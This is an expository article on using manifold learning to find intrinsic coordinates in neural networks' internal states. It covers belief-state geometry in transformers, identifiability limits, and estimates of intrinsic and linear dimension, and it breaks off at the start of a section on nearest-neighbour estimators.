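# Finding intrinsic coordinates in a neural network's internal states by unsupervised manifold learning

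## Internal states, belief states and intrinsic coordinates

Manifold learning is a family of statistical methods for finding low-dimensional structure in high-dimensional data. A neural network's internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers, but these lists may vary in far fewer ways than their length suggests. Researchers use manifold learning to look for the shape that a trained network's internal states trace out, and for a few coordinates that locate each state on that shape. The methods are unsupervised, meaning that they use only the states, without labels for what the network represents. Networks that predict under uncertainty are an especially useful case because researchers can sometimes work out the expected shape from theory in advance.

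### From activations to a cloud of points

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them and passes on a new list. The list at a given layer and moment is called an internal state, or activation vector. If it has 64 entries, it specifies a point in a 64-dimensional space, just as three numbers specify a point in a room.

Most current language models are transformers. Researchers usually record a transformer's internal states from the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Each position in the text has its own vector. A layer first adds the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and then the output of a small network called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Running the transformer on many texts and recording the vector at the same layer each time produces a cloud of points.

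The individual entries of these vectors mean very little. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) separates the extrinsic properties of a cloud of such vectors, like the value of a vector's seventeenth entry or the direction of an axis, from intrinsic ones, like distances measured along the cloud's shape, which stay the same when the whole cloud is rotated. One example compares five autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it) trained separately on the same images of handwritten digits. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the straight directions along which data vary most, gives five nearly identical pictures when fitted to each network separately. It gives a jumble when fitted to the first network and applied to the other four, because whatever the networks have in common lies in the shape of the cloud rather than in its coordinates.

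### Manifolds, charts and coordinates

We can locate a bead on a bent wire in a room with three numbers, its distances from two adjacent walls and from the floor. If we already know where the wire runs, we need only one number, the bead's distance along it. That number is an intrinsic coordinate.

A manifold generalizes the wire to any shape that looks like flat space of a fixed dimension near each of its points, however curved it is as a whole. Up close, a wire looks like a straight line away from its ends, and a rolled sheet of paper looks like a plane. Meila and Zhang (2023) define manifolds formally in *Manifold learning*. Around every point of the manifold there is a patch $U$ and a map $\varphi$ that assigns $d$ numbers to each point in the patch, one-to-one and smoothly in both directions. The pair $(U, \varphi)$ is called a chart. Where two charts overlap, the conversion between their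 numbers must also be smooth. The number $d$ is the same for every chart and is called the manifold's intrinsic dimension.

The coordinates are not unique. Measuring the wire from its other end, or on a scale that stretches one half and compresses the other, gives an equally valid chart. Meila and Zhang therefore warn that two algorithms, or one algorithm run on two samples, may use different coordinate systems, so comparing their outputs requires care.

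One chart is also not always enough. If the ends of the wire are soldered together, the distance along the loop jumps from the full length back to zero at the joint, and moving the starting point only moves the jump. *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics* (2021) describes the consequence for autoencoders that rely on a single chart. They can reduce a circle in three-dimensional space to two numbers per point but not to one, although its intrinsic dimension is one.

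Bending a wire can raise its linear dimension, the number of straight directions needed to contain it, but its intrinsic dimension stays at one. A straight wire needs one direction, a wire bent flat on a table needs two, and a coiled spring needs three. PCA measures the linear dimension. Bending can also bring two points closer together in space without changing the distance along the wire, which is called the geodesic distance. Beads on neighbouring turns of a spring can be a centimetre apart through the air and ten centimetres apart along the wire.

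In a real example from chemistry, 45 numbers describe the configuration of a toluene molecule at any moment, three for each of its 15 atoms. Meila, Koelle and Zhang (2018), in *A regression approach for explaining manifold embedding coordinates*, used a manifold-learning algorithm to map simulated configurations into two dimensions. The points fell close to a one-dimensional curve, and position along the curve matched a single physical quantity, the twist of the bond between the molecule's methyl group and its benzene ring. An embedding is the set of low-dimensional coordinates that such an algorithm assigns, and it does not include their physical meaning. Meila and colleagues call these coordinates abstract and note that experts usually have to work out what they mean physically by inspecting the plots by eye.

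### Hidden Markov models and the belief update

For a network that predicts, the candidate for such a meaning comes from probability theory. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between unseen states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The standard example in this field is Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the main experiment. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes its rules with two parameters, one for how readily the state changes and one for how clearly the symbols reveal it. With the 2024 paper's values, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05.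 The resulting state then emits its own symbol (A for the first state, B for the second, C for the third) with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

An observer who knows these rules but sees only the symbols can never be sure of the hidden state. The best they can do is assign a probability to each of the three states and update these probabilities as symbols arrive. This probability distribution is the belief state.

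The revision is a short calculation. For each symbol $x$, collect the rules in a matrix $T^{(x)}$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, starting in state $i$, moves to state $j$ and emits $x$. For the symbol A this is

$$T^{(A)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.05&0.05\\0.05&0.9&0.05\\0.05&0.05&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.85&0&0\\0&0.075&0\\0&0&0.075\end{pmatrix}$$

where the left-hand matrix holds the probabilities of moving from state to state, and the diagonal of the right-hand one holds the probability that each state emits an A. The top left entry of their product, for example, is 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765. If the old belief is the row vector $\eta$, the new belief after seeing $x$ is

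$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator. The update multiplies the old belief by the matrix for the new symbol, then divides by this sum so that the probabilities again add up to one.

Suppose the observer starts with no information, at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and sees an A. Multiplying by $T^{(A)}$ gives (0.2833, 0.025, 0.025). These sum to 0.3333, the probability the observer had given to seeing an A, and dividing by this sum gives the new belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose the next symbol is a B, whose matrix is the one above with the first and second states exchanged. The product is (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085), the sum is 0.1632, and the belief becomes (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The second state is now the most likely, but the first is still more likely than the third because of the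 earlier A. If the B had come before the A, the first two probabilities would be swapped, so the belief depends on the order of the symbols as well as their counts.

Three probabilities that sum to one have two degrees of freedom, because any two determine the third. The set of all such triples is a triangle, or two-dimensional simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one hidden state, and the centre represents complete ignorance. The three probabilities are a point's barycentric coordinates, the weights that express it as a mixture of the corners. Any two of them can serve as intrinsic coordinates.

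The beliefs that an observer of Mess3 can reach form a fractal inside this triangle. Seeing an A moves every point of the triangle into a smaller triangle towards the first corner, where the probability of the first state is at least 0.37. Seeing a B or a C does the same at the other corners. After the first symbol, no belief returns to the centre, which leaves a hole there. Each later symbol adds shrunken copies of the existing holes to the three smaller triangles, and this continues without end. The reachable beliefs are therefore not strictly a manifold, although the triangle that contains them is.

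### The Mess3 experiment

Shai and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect that a network trained only to predict the next symbol would come to represent this belief state internally. A simpler process, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit forever, illustrates the reason. An observer who knows that the random bit is due and an observer who has seen nothing yet both give even odds for the next symbol, but the first also knows that a 0 will follow it. A predictor that discarded this difference would predict the next symbol just as well but would do worse one step later.

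For the test on Mess3 they trained a small transformer with four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a window of ten symbols. Training ran for a million steps, each on 64 freshly generated sequences. The network received only strings of symbols, never the hidden states or the matrices. Afterwards Shai and colleagues ran it on all possible input sequences and recorded the residual stream after the last layer. For each input they also calculated the true belief $b$ with the update rule. Then they used ordinary linear regression to find the weights $W$ and offsets $c$ for which

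$$b\approx Wa+c$$

held as closely as possible, where $a$ is the internal state. This amounts to looking for a flat, two-dimensional shadow of the 64-dimensional cloud that best matches the triangle. The shadow they found reproduced the fractal, fine detail included, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression on 64 variables is flexible, so Shai and colleagues ran three controls. First, they repeated the analysis on copies of the network saved during training. The fractal emerged gradually and the error fell, which rules out the architecture or the random starting weights as the source of the pattern. Second, they fitted the regression on only 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, a thousand times with different splits. The fractal appeared in the unseen inputs with a similar error. Third, they kept the same set of true beliefs but assigned them to the wrong inputs,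 and the regression then placed every point at the centre of the triangle. This control is probably the most convincing, because the target was exactly the same fractal, and a method that could fit it to any high-dimensional cloud of points would have done so here.

*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) adds detail to the training control and complicates it slightly. Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 similar transformers for ten times as long and found that the error in reading out the beliefs kept falling smoothly, roughly as a power law. In one further network, trained for 100 million steps, the error stopped falling, rose and then seemed to level off. A finite transformer cannot express the exact Bayesian belief, so Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training may be converging on a close approximation.

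A more basic worry is that Mess3 alone cannot distinguish a network that holds beliefs from one that holds only forecasts for the next symbol. Under its rules, the correct forecast for an A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the first state, and the same formula holds for B and C with their own states. The correct forecasts therefore form a smaller copy of the belief triangle, including its fractal. Any network that predicts well must produce something close to that copy at its output, whether or not it also holds beliefs.

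Shai and colleagues addressed this with a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. It has five hidden states and 36 distinct belief states, many of which share the same forecast. No single layer of the network trained on this process contained the belief geometry, but it appeared when they joined the vectors from all layers into one. Distances between points in this representation agreed well with distances between true beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement) and poorly with distances between forecasts (0.31). A longer vector makes a regression easier to fit, but a network that stored only forecasts should not have produced such different R² values.

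The 2024 experiment established that the network represents belief states, but Shai and colleagues say they did not test directly whether it uses this representation to carry out Bayesian updating. Later extensions of the finding include *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), which covers networks trained on several processes at once, and *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), which uses ordinary-looking text with a hidden variable planted in it. Jerpelea could read out the belief with an R² of 0.49 at the best layer.

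### Working without the answers

In the Mess3 experiment, Shai and colleagues knew the process, so they calculated the correct belief for each input and used these beliefs as labels for the regression. The regression found a triangle because the labels specified the triangle and where each point belonged in it. Could someone who did not know the process have found the triangle and its axes from the cloud of internal states alone?

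The original procedure is supervised probing, which uses labels to train a simple model, called a probe, to read a known variable from internal states. A probe can show that the variable is readable, and the researcher knows what its output represents because they supplied the labels. But it cannot find a variable that nobody thought to label. Unsupervised embedding uses only the recorded states to compute a few coordinates that preserve some feature of the cloud they form, such as its directions of greatest variation or the distances between neighbours. It may well reveal something unexpected, but it doesn't identify what the coordinates represent.

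Regression onto belief states and unsupervised embedding can pick out different parts of a network's internal states, as the Mess3 network shows. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) took the transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained and fitted the same kind of regression. It read out the beliefs with a squared error of about 0.0001, but from a plane along which the internal states hardly vary, with a variance of around 0.00000001. When they added a penalty on large weights, the error rose to 0.004 and the regression used a different plane, with a variance of about 5. An embedding method that responds to large variation could never find the first plane but might find the second.

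That chance seems good, at least in small networks. Piotrowski and colleagues applied PCA to single-layer transformers trained on Mess3, and the belief fractal appeared in the final residual stream without any regression on beliefs. Simplex, the research group behind much of this work, calls the analysis "straight up PCA" and therefore unsupervised. The projection is unsupervised, but the finding as a whole is less so, because Piotrowski and colleagues already knew what the fractal was, coloured the points by their true beliefs, and in some cases rotated the PCA axes slightly to line up with directions given by the theory.

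Activations recorded one step earlier in the same networks, after attention but before the MLP, show how much that knowledge mattered. PCA again gives an intricate fractal, but a different one. Piotrowski and colleagues could explain why. Attention can only add up separate contributions from earlier symbols, whereas in true Bayesian updating the effect of each symbol depends on those before it. Beliefs computed under attention's restriction therefore form a different pattern. A researcher without the theory would have two fractals and no obvious reason to regard either one as the belief state.

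In Mess3, finding the barycentric coordinates also requires inferring where the corners would be, because no recorded point sits at one. Even an endless run of As never raises the probability of the first state above 0.989.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, attempts the harder task of finding belief geometry without supervision. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Levinson's procedure groups these directions and tests whether the activity within each group fits a simplex. On a toy transformer trained on five hidden processes at once, it recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61 when compared afterwards with the known beliefs. On Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, it produced 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the simplex predicted the next token better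 than any single direction did on at least one of two sets of test samples. Levinson calls this preliminary evidence. Gemma's true beliefs are unknown, so the candidates can't be checked against them as the toy model's results were.

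## Which coordinates the data can determine

If a researcher could record infinitely many of a network's internal states without error, they would know the exact shape of the cloud those states form, but many different sets of coordinates would still describe it equally well.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value fits the full distribution of the observations. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple example of a quantity that isn't identifiable. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so no number of tosses can distinguish $\mu = 1, \sigma = 2$ from $\mu = 2, \sigma = 4$.

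Coordinates on a manifold have the same problem. Let $g$ be the map from coordinates $z$ to internal states, so that $x=g(z)$. Take any smooth function $q$ with a smooth inverse, and give every point the new label $z'=q(z)$. With the new map $g'=g\circ q^{-1}$,

$$g'(z')=g(q^{-1}(q(z)))=g(z)=x$$

so the new coordinates produce exactly the same states as the old ones. On a bent wire, $q$ can only stretch, compress or reverse the scale. With two coordinates it can also mix them, for example by turning $(u,v)$ into $(u,\,v+u^2)$. To prefer one chart over another, a researcher has to assume something about the coordinates or about the map.

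### Why independence is not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods that assume the true coordinates vary independently of each other and look for coordinates with this property. Independence rules out very little if the map can be any smooth invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions in that case, generalizing a construction that Darmois published in 1952.

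Take two variables that are clearly related, such as a child's age $x_1$ and height $x_2$. Replace height with the child's height percentile among children of the same age:

$$z=P(X_2<x_2\mid X_1=x_1)$$

At every age, a quarter of children fall below the 25th height percentile for their age, and half fall below the 50th. The percentile therefore has the same distribution at every age, which means it is independent of age. Replacing height with percentile also loses no information, because height can be recovered from age and percentile together.

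The same argument works if we replace age with any smooth combination $h(x_1,x_2)$ that varies with $x_1$. Pairing $h$ with the percentile of $x_2$ among points that share the same value of $h$ gives another independent pair, and each choice of $h$ gives a different one. Knowing how each true coordinate is distributed doesn't help us identify them, because we can stretch the percentile scale to give the new variable any continuous distribution. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes the version for more variables, which replaces each variable in turn with its percentile among points that share the same values of the earlier ones.

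For example, suppose the true coordinates $(s_1,s_2)$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and consider the point (0.2, 0.6), whose coordinates sum to 0.8. The first new coordinate is the percentile of this sum, which is 0.32 because the part of the square with a smaller sum has area 0.32. The points with the same sum form a line segment, and $s_2$ is below 0.6 on three quarters of it, so the second new coordinate is 0.75. Applying this recipe to every point gives two new coordinates that are also independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each new coordinate mixes both of the originals, but no test of independence can identify which pair is the original.

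### What further assumptions buy

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) offers a convenient way to compare assumptions. An assumption about the map allows one set of relabellings, and an assumption about the coordinates allows another. Only the relabellings in both sets remain.

If the map is linear, the data determine the coordinates only up to an invertible linear transformation. If the coordinates are also independent with equal variances, only rotations and reflections remain. Gaussian coordinates can't be narrowed down further, because their joint distribution looks the same from every angle. Two uniform coordinates, however, fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes the new coordinates dependent, because when one is extreme, the other has to be near the middle. More generally, independent, non-Gaussian coordinates are identifiable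 up to their order and sign.

For curved maps, distances can do the work that linearity did. A map is a local isometry if every small step in the coordinates moves the internal state by the same length. If $J(z)$ is the matrix of the map's partial derivatives, this means

$$J(z)^{\top}J(z)=I$$

at every point. Suppose two charts of the same connected manifold both have this property. The conversion between them then preserves lengths too, and by a nineteenth-century theorem of Liouville it must have the form $z'=Uz+b$, where $U$ is a rotation or reflection and $b$ is a shift. For the wire, this leaves distance along it, measured from any starting point in either direction. The theorem helps only if such a chart exists. A rolled sheet of paper has one because it can unroll without stretching. A patch of a sphere doesn't, which is why every flat map of the Earth distorts distances.

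Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, combined the two ideas. Local isometry determines the coordinates except for a rotation, and if the coordinates are also independent and non-Gaussian, only their order, sign and shift remain undetermined. Their procedure applies Hessian eigenmaps, a manifold-learning method that fits a small flat patch around each point and aligns the patches, and then runs linear ICA on the result. On computer-generated cat pictures that varied only in fur colour and pose, the recovered coordinates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.39 for an autoencoder. The test was favourable because Horan and colleagues drew the two factors independently from uniform distributions.

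No trained network will meet these conditions exactly. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, therefore asked what happens when the map is only close to a local isometry. They measured its departure with a number $\Theta$, which is zero for an exact local isometry, and proved that for small $\Theta$ the average correlation between recovered and true coordinates is at least

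$$1-C\,\Theta^2$$

where $C$ does not depend on the map. Halving the departure thus cuts the largest possible loss to a quarter. The guarantee applies only to the chart that comes closest to preserving distances among all those that fit the data, and finding that chart is a difficult optimization problem.

Other identifiability theorems are more fragile. Some assume that the map is piecewise linear, as it is in many neural networks, but piecewise linear maps can approximate any continuous map as closely as we like. Buchholz and Schölkopf showed the problem with a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud. They twisted it by rotating each point through an angle that depended on its distance from the centre, which leaves the distribution unchanged. They then built a piecewise linear approximation of the twist. In theory, this approximation is identifiable up to a linear map, but when they started training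 an autoencoder from the correct answer, it moved away from that answer and towards a simple rotation.

For beliefs, independence is probably the less realistic of the two assumptions. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) points out that even height and weight aren't independent. Belief coordinates can't be, because they are probabilities that sum to 1. If one hidden state has probability 0.9, no other can have more than 0.1. A linear change of axes doesn't remove this dependence, because independent coordinates with a limited range fill a rectangle or box, and the possible beliefs over three hidden states form a triangle, which no linear change can turn into a rectangle. The robustness theorem also requires the probability density to stay above some positive level throughout a connected region, and the holes in the Mess3 fractal rule that out.

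Independence may still separate one belief triangle from another when a network tracks several unrelated processes. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives identifiability results for factors that each have several coordinates, and replaces statistical independence with conditions on how each factor acts on the data.

The order in which states occur can also help determine the coordinates. If the coordinates are independent time series, each must be independent of the others' past and future as well as their present. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that, when each series depends strongly enough on its own past, this condition determines everything about the coordinates except their order and a separate stretching or reversal of each one. Data from several environments can help in a similar way, but Montagna (2025) notes in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance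 Principle* that the number of environments usually has to grow in proportion to the number of coordinates.

*Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) constructs coordinates around one point at a time instead of a single chart for the whole manifold. Riemannian ICA takes two inputs: the probability density of the data and a metric, which gives the length of a small step at each location. It locates nearby points by the direction and length of the shortest path from the chosen point. These coordinates are unique up to a rotation or reflection. The method then rotates the axes until the matrix of second derivatives of the log density at the chosen point is diagonal, as it would be for independent coordinates. If the diagonal entries all differ, the axes are determined up to order and sign.

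Riemannian ICA extends this approach to curved manifolds. Cunningham tested it on four geometries with 32 or 36 hidden sources each, and the recovered sources had a correlation of 1.00 with the true ones regardless of the coordinates used to describe the points. Ordinary linear ICA scored 0.99 on a torus described by angles but 0.54 on the same torus described by sines and cosines. However, Cunningham supplied Riemannian ICA with the correct metric and density. A researcher studying a network's internal states would have to choose the metric, and the result would depend on that choice. The exact calculation also requires too much computation for typical pretrained networks.

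### A stretch that leaves the computation unchanged

Suppose part of a network holds two coordinates in an internal state $a=(u,v)$, with both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the next layer starts by computing $Wa$. Now stretch the first coordinate fivefold with the matrix

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and replace the next layer's weights $W$ with $WS^{-1}$. The layer now computes $WS^{-1}Sa$, which is still $Wa$. Everything downstream is identical, including the network's output.

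The stretch changes distances, though. In the original square, the point (0, 0) is 0.2 from (0.2, 0) and 0.6 from (0, 0.6). The stretch moves (0.2, 0) to (1, 0), so (0, 0.6) is now the closer of the two. Any method that starts from nearest neighbours may therefore link different points. The stretch also affects PCA. Both directions have the same variance in the original square, but after the stretch the first coordinate accounts for 25/26 of the variance, or about 96%. A researcher who kept enough directions to explain 95% would then keep only one.

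The isometry theorem applies both before and after the stretch. It gives a square in one case and a rectangle five times as long as it is wide in the other. Both answers are correct for their input distances, and the computation gives no reason to prefer either. ICA is less sensitive to the stretch because it undoes any invertible linear map before looking for independent axes.

This freedom is more limited in a transformer. Most transformers rescale each residual-stream vector to a standard length before a layer reads it, and stretching some directions more than others would change the result of that rescaling. But low variance still doesn't reliably mean that a direction is unimportant. In the Mess3 network, Emneby, Yocum and Allen read the beliefs most accurately from a plane with almost no variance.

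### Measuring distance by the output

An alternative is to compare what the network outputs from each internal state. A stretch that the next layer undoes has no effect on this comparison. For a language model, the output is a probability distribution over the next token, and a common measure of the difference between two such distributions $p$ and $q$ is the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

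The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible outcomes. Because it uses the square roots of probabilities, changes to small probabilities affect it more. A shift from 50:50 to 60:40 is a distance of 0.07, while an equal shift of ten percentage points from 1:99 to 11:89 is a distance of 0.17.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) explains the formula geometrically. Because probabilities sum to one, taking their square roots turns each distribution into a point on a sphere of radius one. Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between two such points, divided by $\sqrt2$. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) uses it to study how language models handle the days of the week, with the seven day names and everything else as the eight possible outcomes. Adding up the distances between successive outputs as an internal state moves gives the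 length of its path, measured by the change in output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that distances between internal states roughly agree with distances between outputs for days and months in Llama 3.1 8B.

Output distance has its own drawbacks. It depends on which outputs the researcher includes, and it treats two states as identical if they give the same forecast for the next token. In the process that Shai and colleagues used in 2024 to separate beliefs from forecasts, many different belief states share a next-token forecast. Comparing forecasts for longer stretches of text would separate them but take more computation. The problem of flat maps also returns. With three possible outcomes, the square roots turn the triangle of distributions into an eighth of a sphere's surface, and no flat chart preserves distances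 along that surface. Hellinger distance is reasonable for many purposes, but the researcher still has to choose it.

### Why the corners of a belief triangle are ambiguous

So far the data have been the network's internal states. We can also ask whether, in the theory that predicts those states, a process that emits symbols determines its own belief states.

Under a hidden Markov model, the probability of a sequence $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is the starting belief multiplied by the matrix for each symbol in turn, and finally by a column of ones:

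$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\eta\,T^{(x_1)}\cdots T^{(x_n)}\mathbf 1$$

For any invertible matrix $M$, we can replace $\eta$ with $\eta M$, each $T^{(x)}$ with $M^{-1}T^{(x)}M$, and $\mathbf 1$ with $M^{-1}\mathbf 1$. Each $M$ then cancels with the $M^{-1}$ next to it, so every sequence keeps its probability. Each belief, however, is multiplied by $M$.

This is the only freedom if neither model has redundant dimensions. The probability of any future is a weighted sum of the entries of the current belief, so a list of probabilities for enough different futures determines the belief. The process determines the list, so the beliefs in any two such models are linear functions of the same list. *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models* (Riechers and Elliott, 2025) shows how to check whether two models describe the same process by converting both to one standard form.

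That form is a generalized hidden Markov model. Shai and colleagues (2026) use such models to predict the geometry of a transformer's internal states. The formula above still holds, but the entries of the resulting vector need not be probabilities of hidden states. Shai and colleagues call this vector a predictive vector because it contains exactly the information the past gives about the future. An ordinary belief state is a special case.

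For Mess3, requiring genuine probabilities does not determine the corners of the triangle. We can choose three new corners inside the old triangle, at (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) and the two rearrangements of these numbers. The updates for A, B and C each carry the new triangle into itself. Every belief the observer can reach is therefore a mixture of the new corners, and the update rules, rewritten in terms of the mixing weights, form a valid hidden Markov model. This model gives every sequence of As, Bs and Cs the same probability as Mess3, but its hidden states are different. An observer who is certain of the first state expects an A next with probability 0.773 in the original model and 0.766 in the new one. Corners slightly outside the old triangle also work.

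If we also assume that each symbol depends only on the hidden state the process has just reached, we can identify the original corners, up to their order. The new model violates this assumption, because a move into the first state emits an A with probability 0.85 if the process was already there and 0.92 if it came from another state. The assumption may be sensible, but no amount of data can test it, because both models give every sequence of symbols the same probability.

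This matters for any method that fits a simplex to internal states. In Mess3, a method that fitted the tightest possible triangle around the beliefs would place its corners at the points the beliefs approach when a single symbol repeats endlessly. That triangle also gives a valid set of hidden states, but not the ones Shai and colleagues used to generate the data. Shai and colleagues note that quantum models of some other processes may have no preferred set of hidden states, and that their predictive vectors can lie in a ball, which has no corners.

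### What survives relabelling

A continuous relabelling with a continuous inverse can remove corners, for example by bending a triangle into a disc, but it preserves the intrinsic dimension, the number of separate pieces and the number of holes. It therefore cannot close the gap at the centre of the Mess3 fractal.

An invertible linear map preserves straight lines, midpoints and the corners of a point cloud's outline. A researcher can therefore look for a triangular outline without knowing which linear map the network has applied. But nearest neighbours, angles and the directions of greatest variation are guaranteed to be preserved only if the map scales all distances by the same factor.

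## How many coordinates there are

Relabelling cannot change how many coordinates a manifold has, so it makes sense to estimate that number before looking for the coordinates. But "dimension" can refer to three counts, which differ even for simple shapes.

### Three counts for one shape

A flat ring has an intrinsic dimension of one and a linear dimension of two. Drawing it without overlap also takes two dimensions, because any continuous map from a ring to a line sends at least two points to the same place.

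Ripples can raise the linear dimension without changing the other two counts. As $t$ runs from 0 to $2\pi$, the point

$$\left(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \tfrac12\cos 3t,\ \tfrac12\sin 3t\right)$$

traces a closed curve that needs four straight directions. We can still draw it in two dimensions by keeping only the first two entries, which give back the flat ring. If we cut the rippled ring open, we can straighten it into a segment, and one dimension is enough.

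| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Linear dimension | Dimensions needed to draw it without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ring | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rippled ring | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Rippled ring, cut open | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Rolled sheet of paper | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Surface of a sphere | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Hassler Whitney proved in the 1940s that any smooth manifold of intrinsic dimension $d$ can fit in $2d$ dimensions without intersecting itself. Its linear dimension can be arbitrarily large, even when $d$ is small, because we can keep adding ripples in new directions.

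*Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) proposes that the intrinsic dimension reflects the variables a population of neurons encodes, while the linear dimension (which the paper calls "embedding dimensionality") reflects how the population processes them.

### One count on a rippled curve

A language model that predicts line breaks, for example, has to track how many characters the current line already contains, because many documents break their lines at a fixed width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the residual stream in an early layer over all tokens with the same character count. The averages for counts 1 to 150 lie along a twisting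 curve.

The curve's intrinsic dimension is one, because only the count varies along it. Its linear dimension is about six, since six principal components capture 95% of the variance of the 150 averages. Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 probes, one to detect each count, and six components capture 82% of the variance of the probes' weight vectors. Neither percentage is a share of the residual stream's full variance. Averaging removes most of what the model represents about the rest of the text, and it requires knowing the count for every token.

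A linear probe can read the count with an R² of 0.985, a result that either a straight line or a curve that also bends in other directions could produce. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a straight line would work badly because the model would have to either make the vectors for high counts very long or crowd neighbouring counts together. Using 150 separate directions would take up too many dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths and neighbouring counts distinguishable.

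The ripples are a side effect of this compromise. Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar to those for nearby counts and perpendicular to the rest. This is easy in 150 dimensions, but in five or six, the similarity falls below zero as the gap between counts grows, then rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern by projecting an ideal 150-dimensional circle onto its five main directions.

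The extra dimensions are also useful for computation. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line width, which helps the model detect when a line of text is about to end. If the counts lay along a straight line, a linear map could only stretch or flip them. The six components therefore reflect how the model stores and uses one variable rather than six.

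### Counting straight directions with PCA

To estimate linear dimension with PCA, subtract the average from the recorded states, compute their covariance matrix and sort its eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance along one principal direction. The cumulative explained variance of the first $k$ directions is

$$\mathrm{CEV}(k)=\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_D}$$

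where $D$ is the length of each vector. The estimate is the smallest $k$ for which this fraction reaches a chosen threshold, often 95%.

The number of dimensions depends on the threshold chosen for cumulative explained variance. The rippled ring above has variances of 0.5, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125, so its cumulative explained variance is 40%, 80%, 90% and then 100%. A threshold of 80% gives two dimensions, 90% gives three and 95% gives four.

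Noise raises the estimated number of coordinates. Suppose a flat ring of radius one sits in a 64-dimensional residual stream, and each entry has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ring contributes a variance of 0.5 in each of two directions, and the noise contributes 0.01 in each of the 64. The total variance is 1.64, and PCA needs 56 directions to account for 95% of it.

Small samples lower it. After centring, $N$ points span at most $N-1$ directions, and even a larger sample makes some directions look more important than others by chance. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, gives the standard result for pure noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. In large samples the eigenvalues spread over the range

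$$\sigma^2\left(1\pm\sqrt{D/N}\right)^2$$

With 64 directions and 256 points, the largest eigenvalue is about nine times the smallest, although all the true variances are equal. The 95% threshold therefore keeps fewer than the 61 directions it would keep with unlimited data.

The number of directions PCA finds also depends on how much of the curve it covers. Within one sixth of the flat ring, the curve is nearly straight, and one direction holds 98% of the variance. PCA on small patches can therefore estimate intrinsic dimension, but only if the patches are small compared with the bends and large compared with the noise.

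### Counting from nearest neighbours

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TWO-NN, a widely used estimator of intrinsic dimension. It uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

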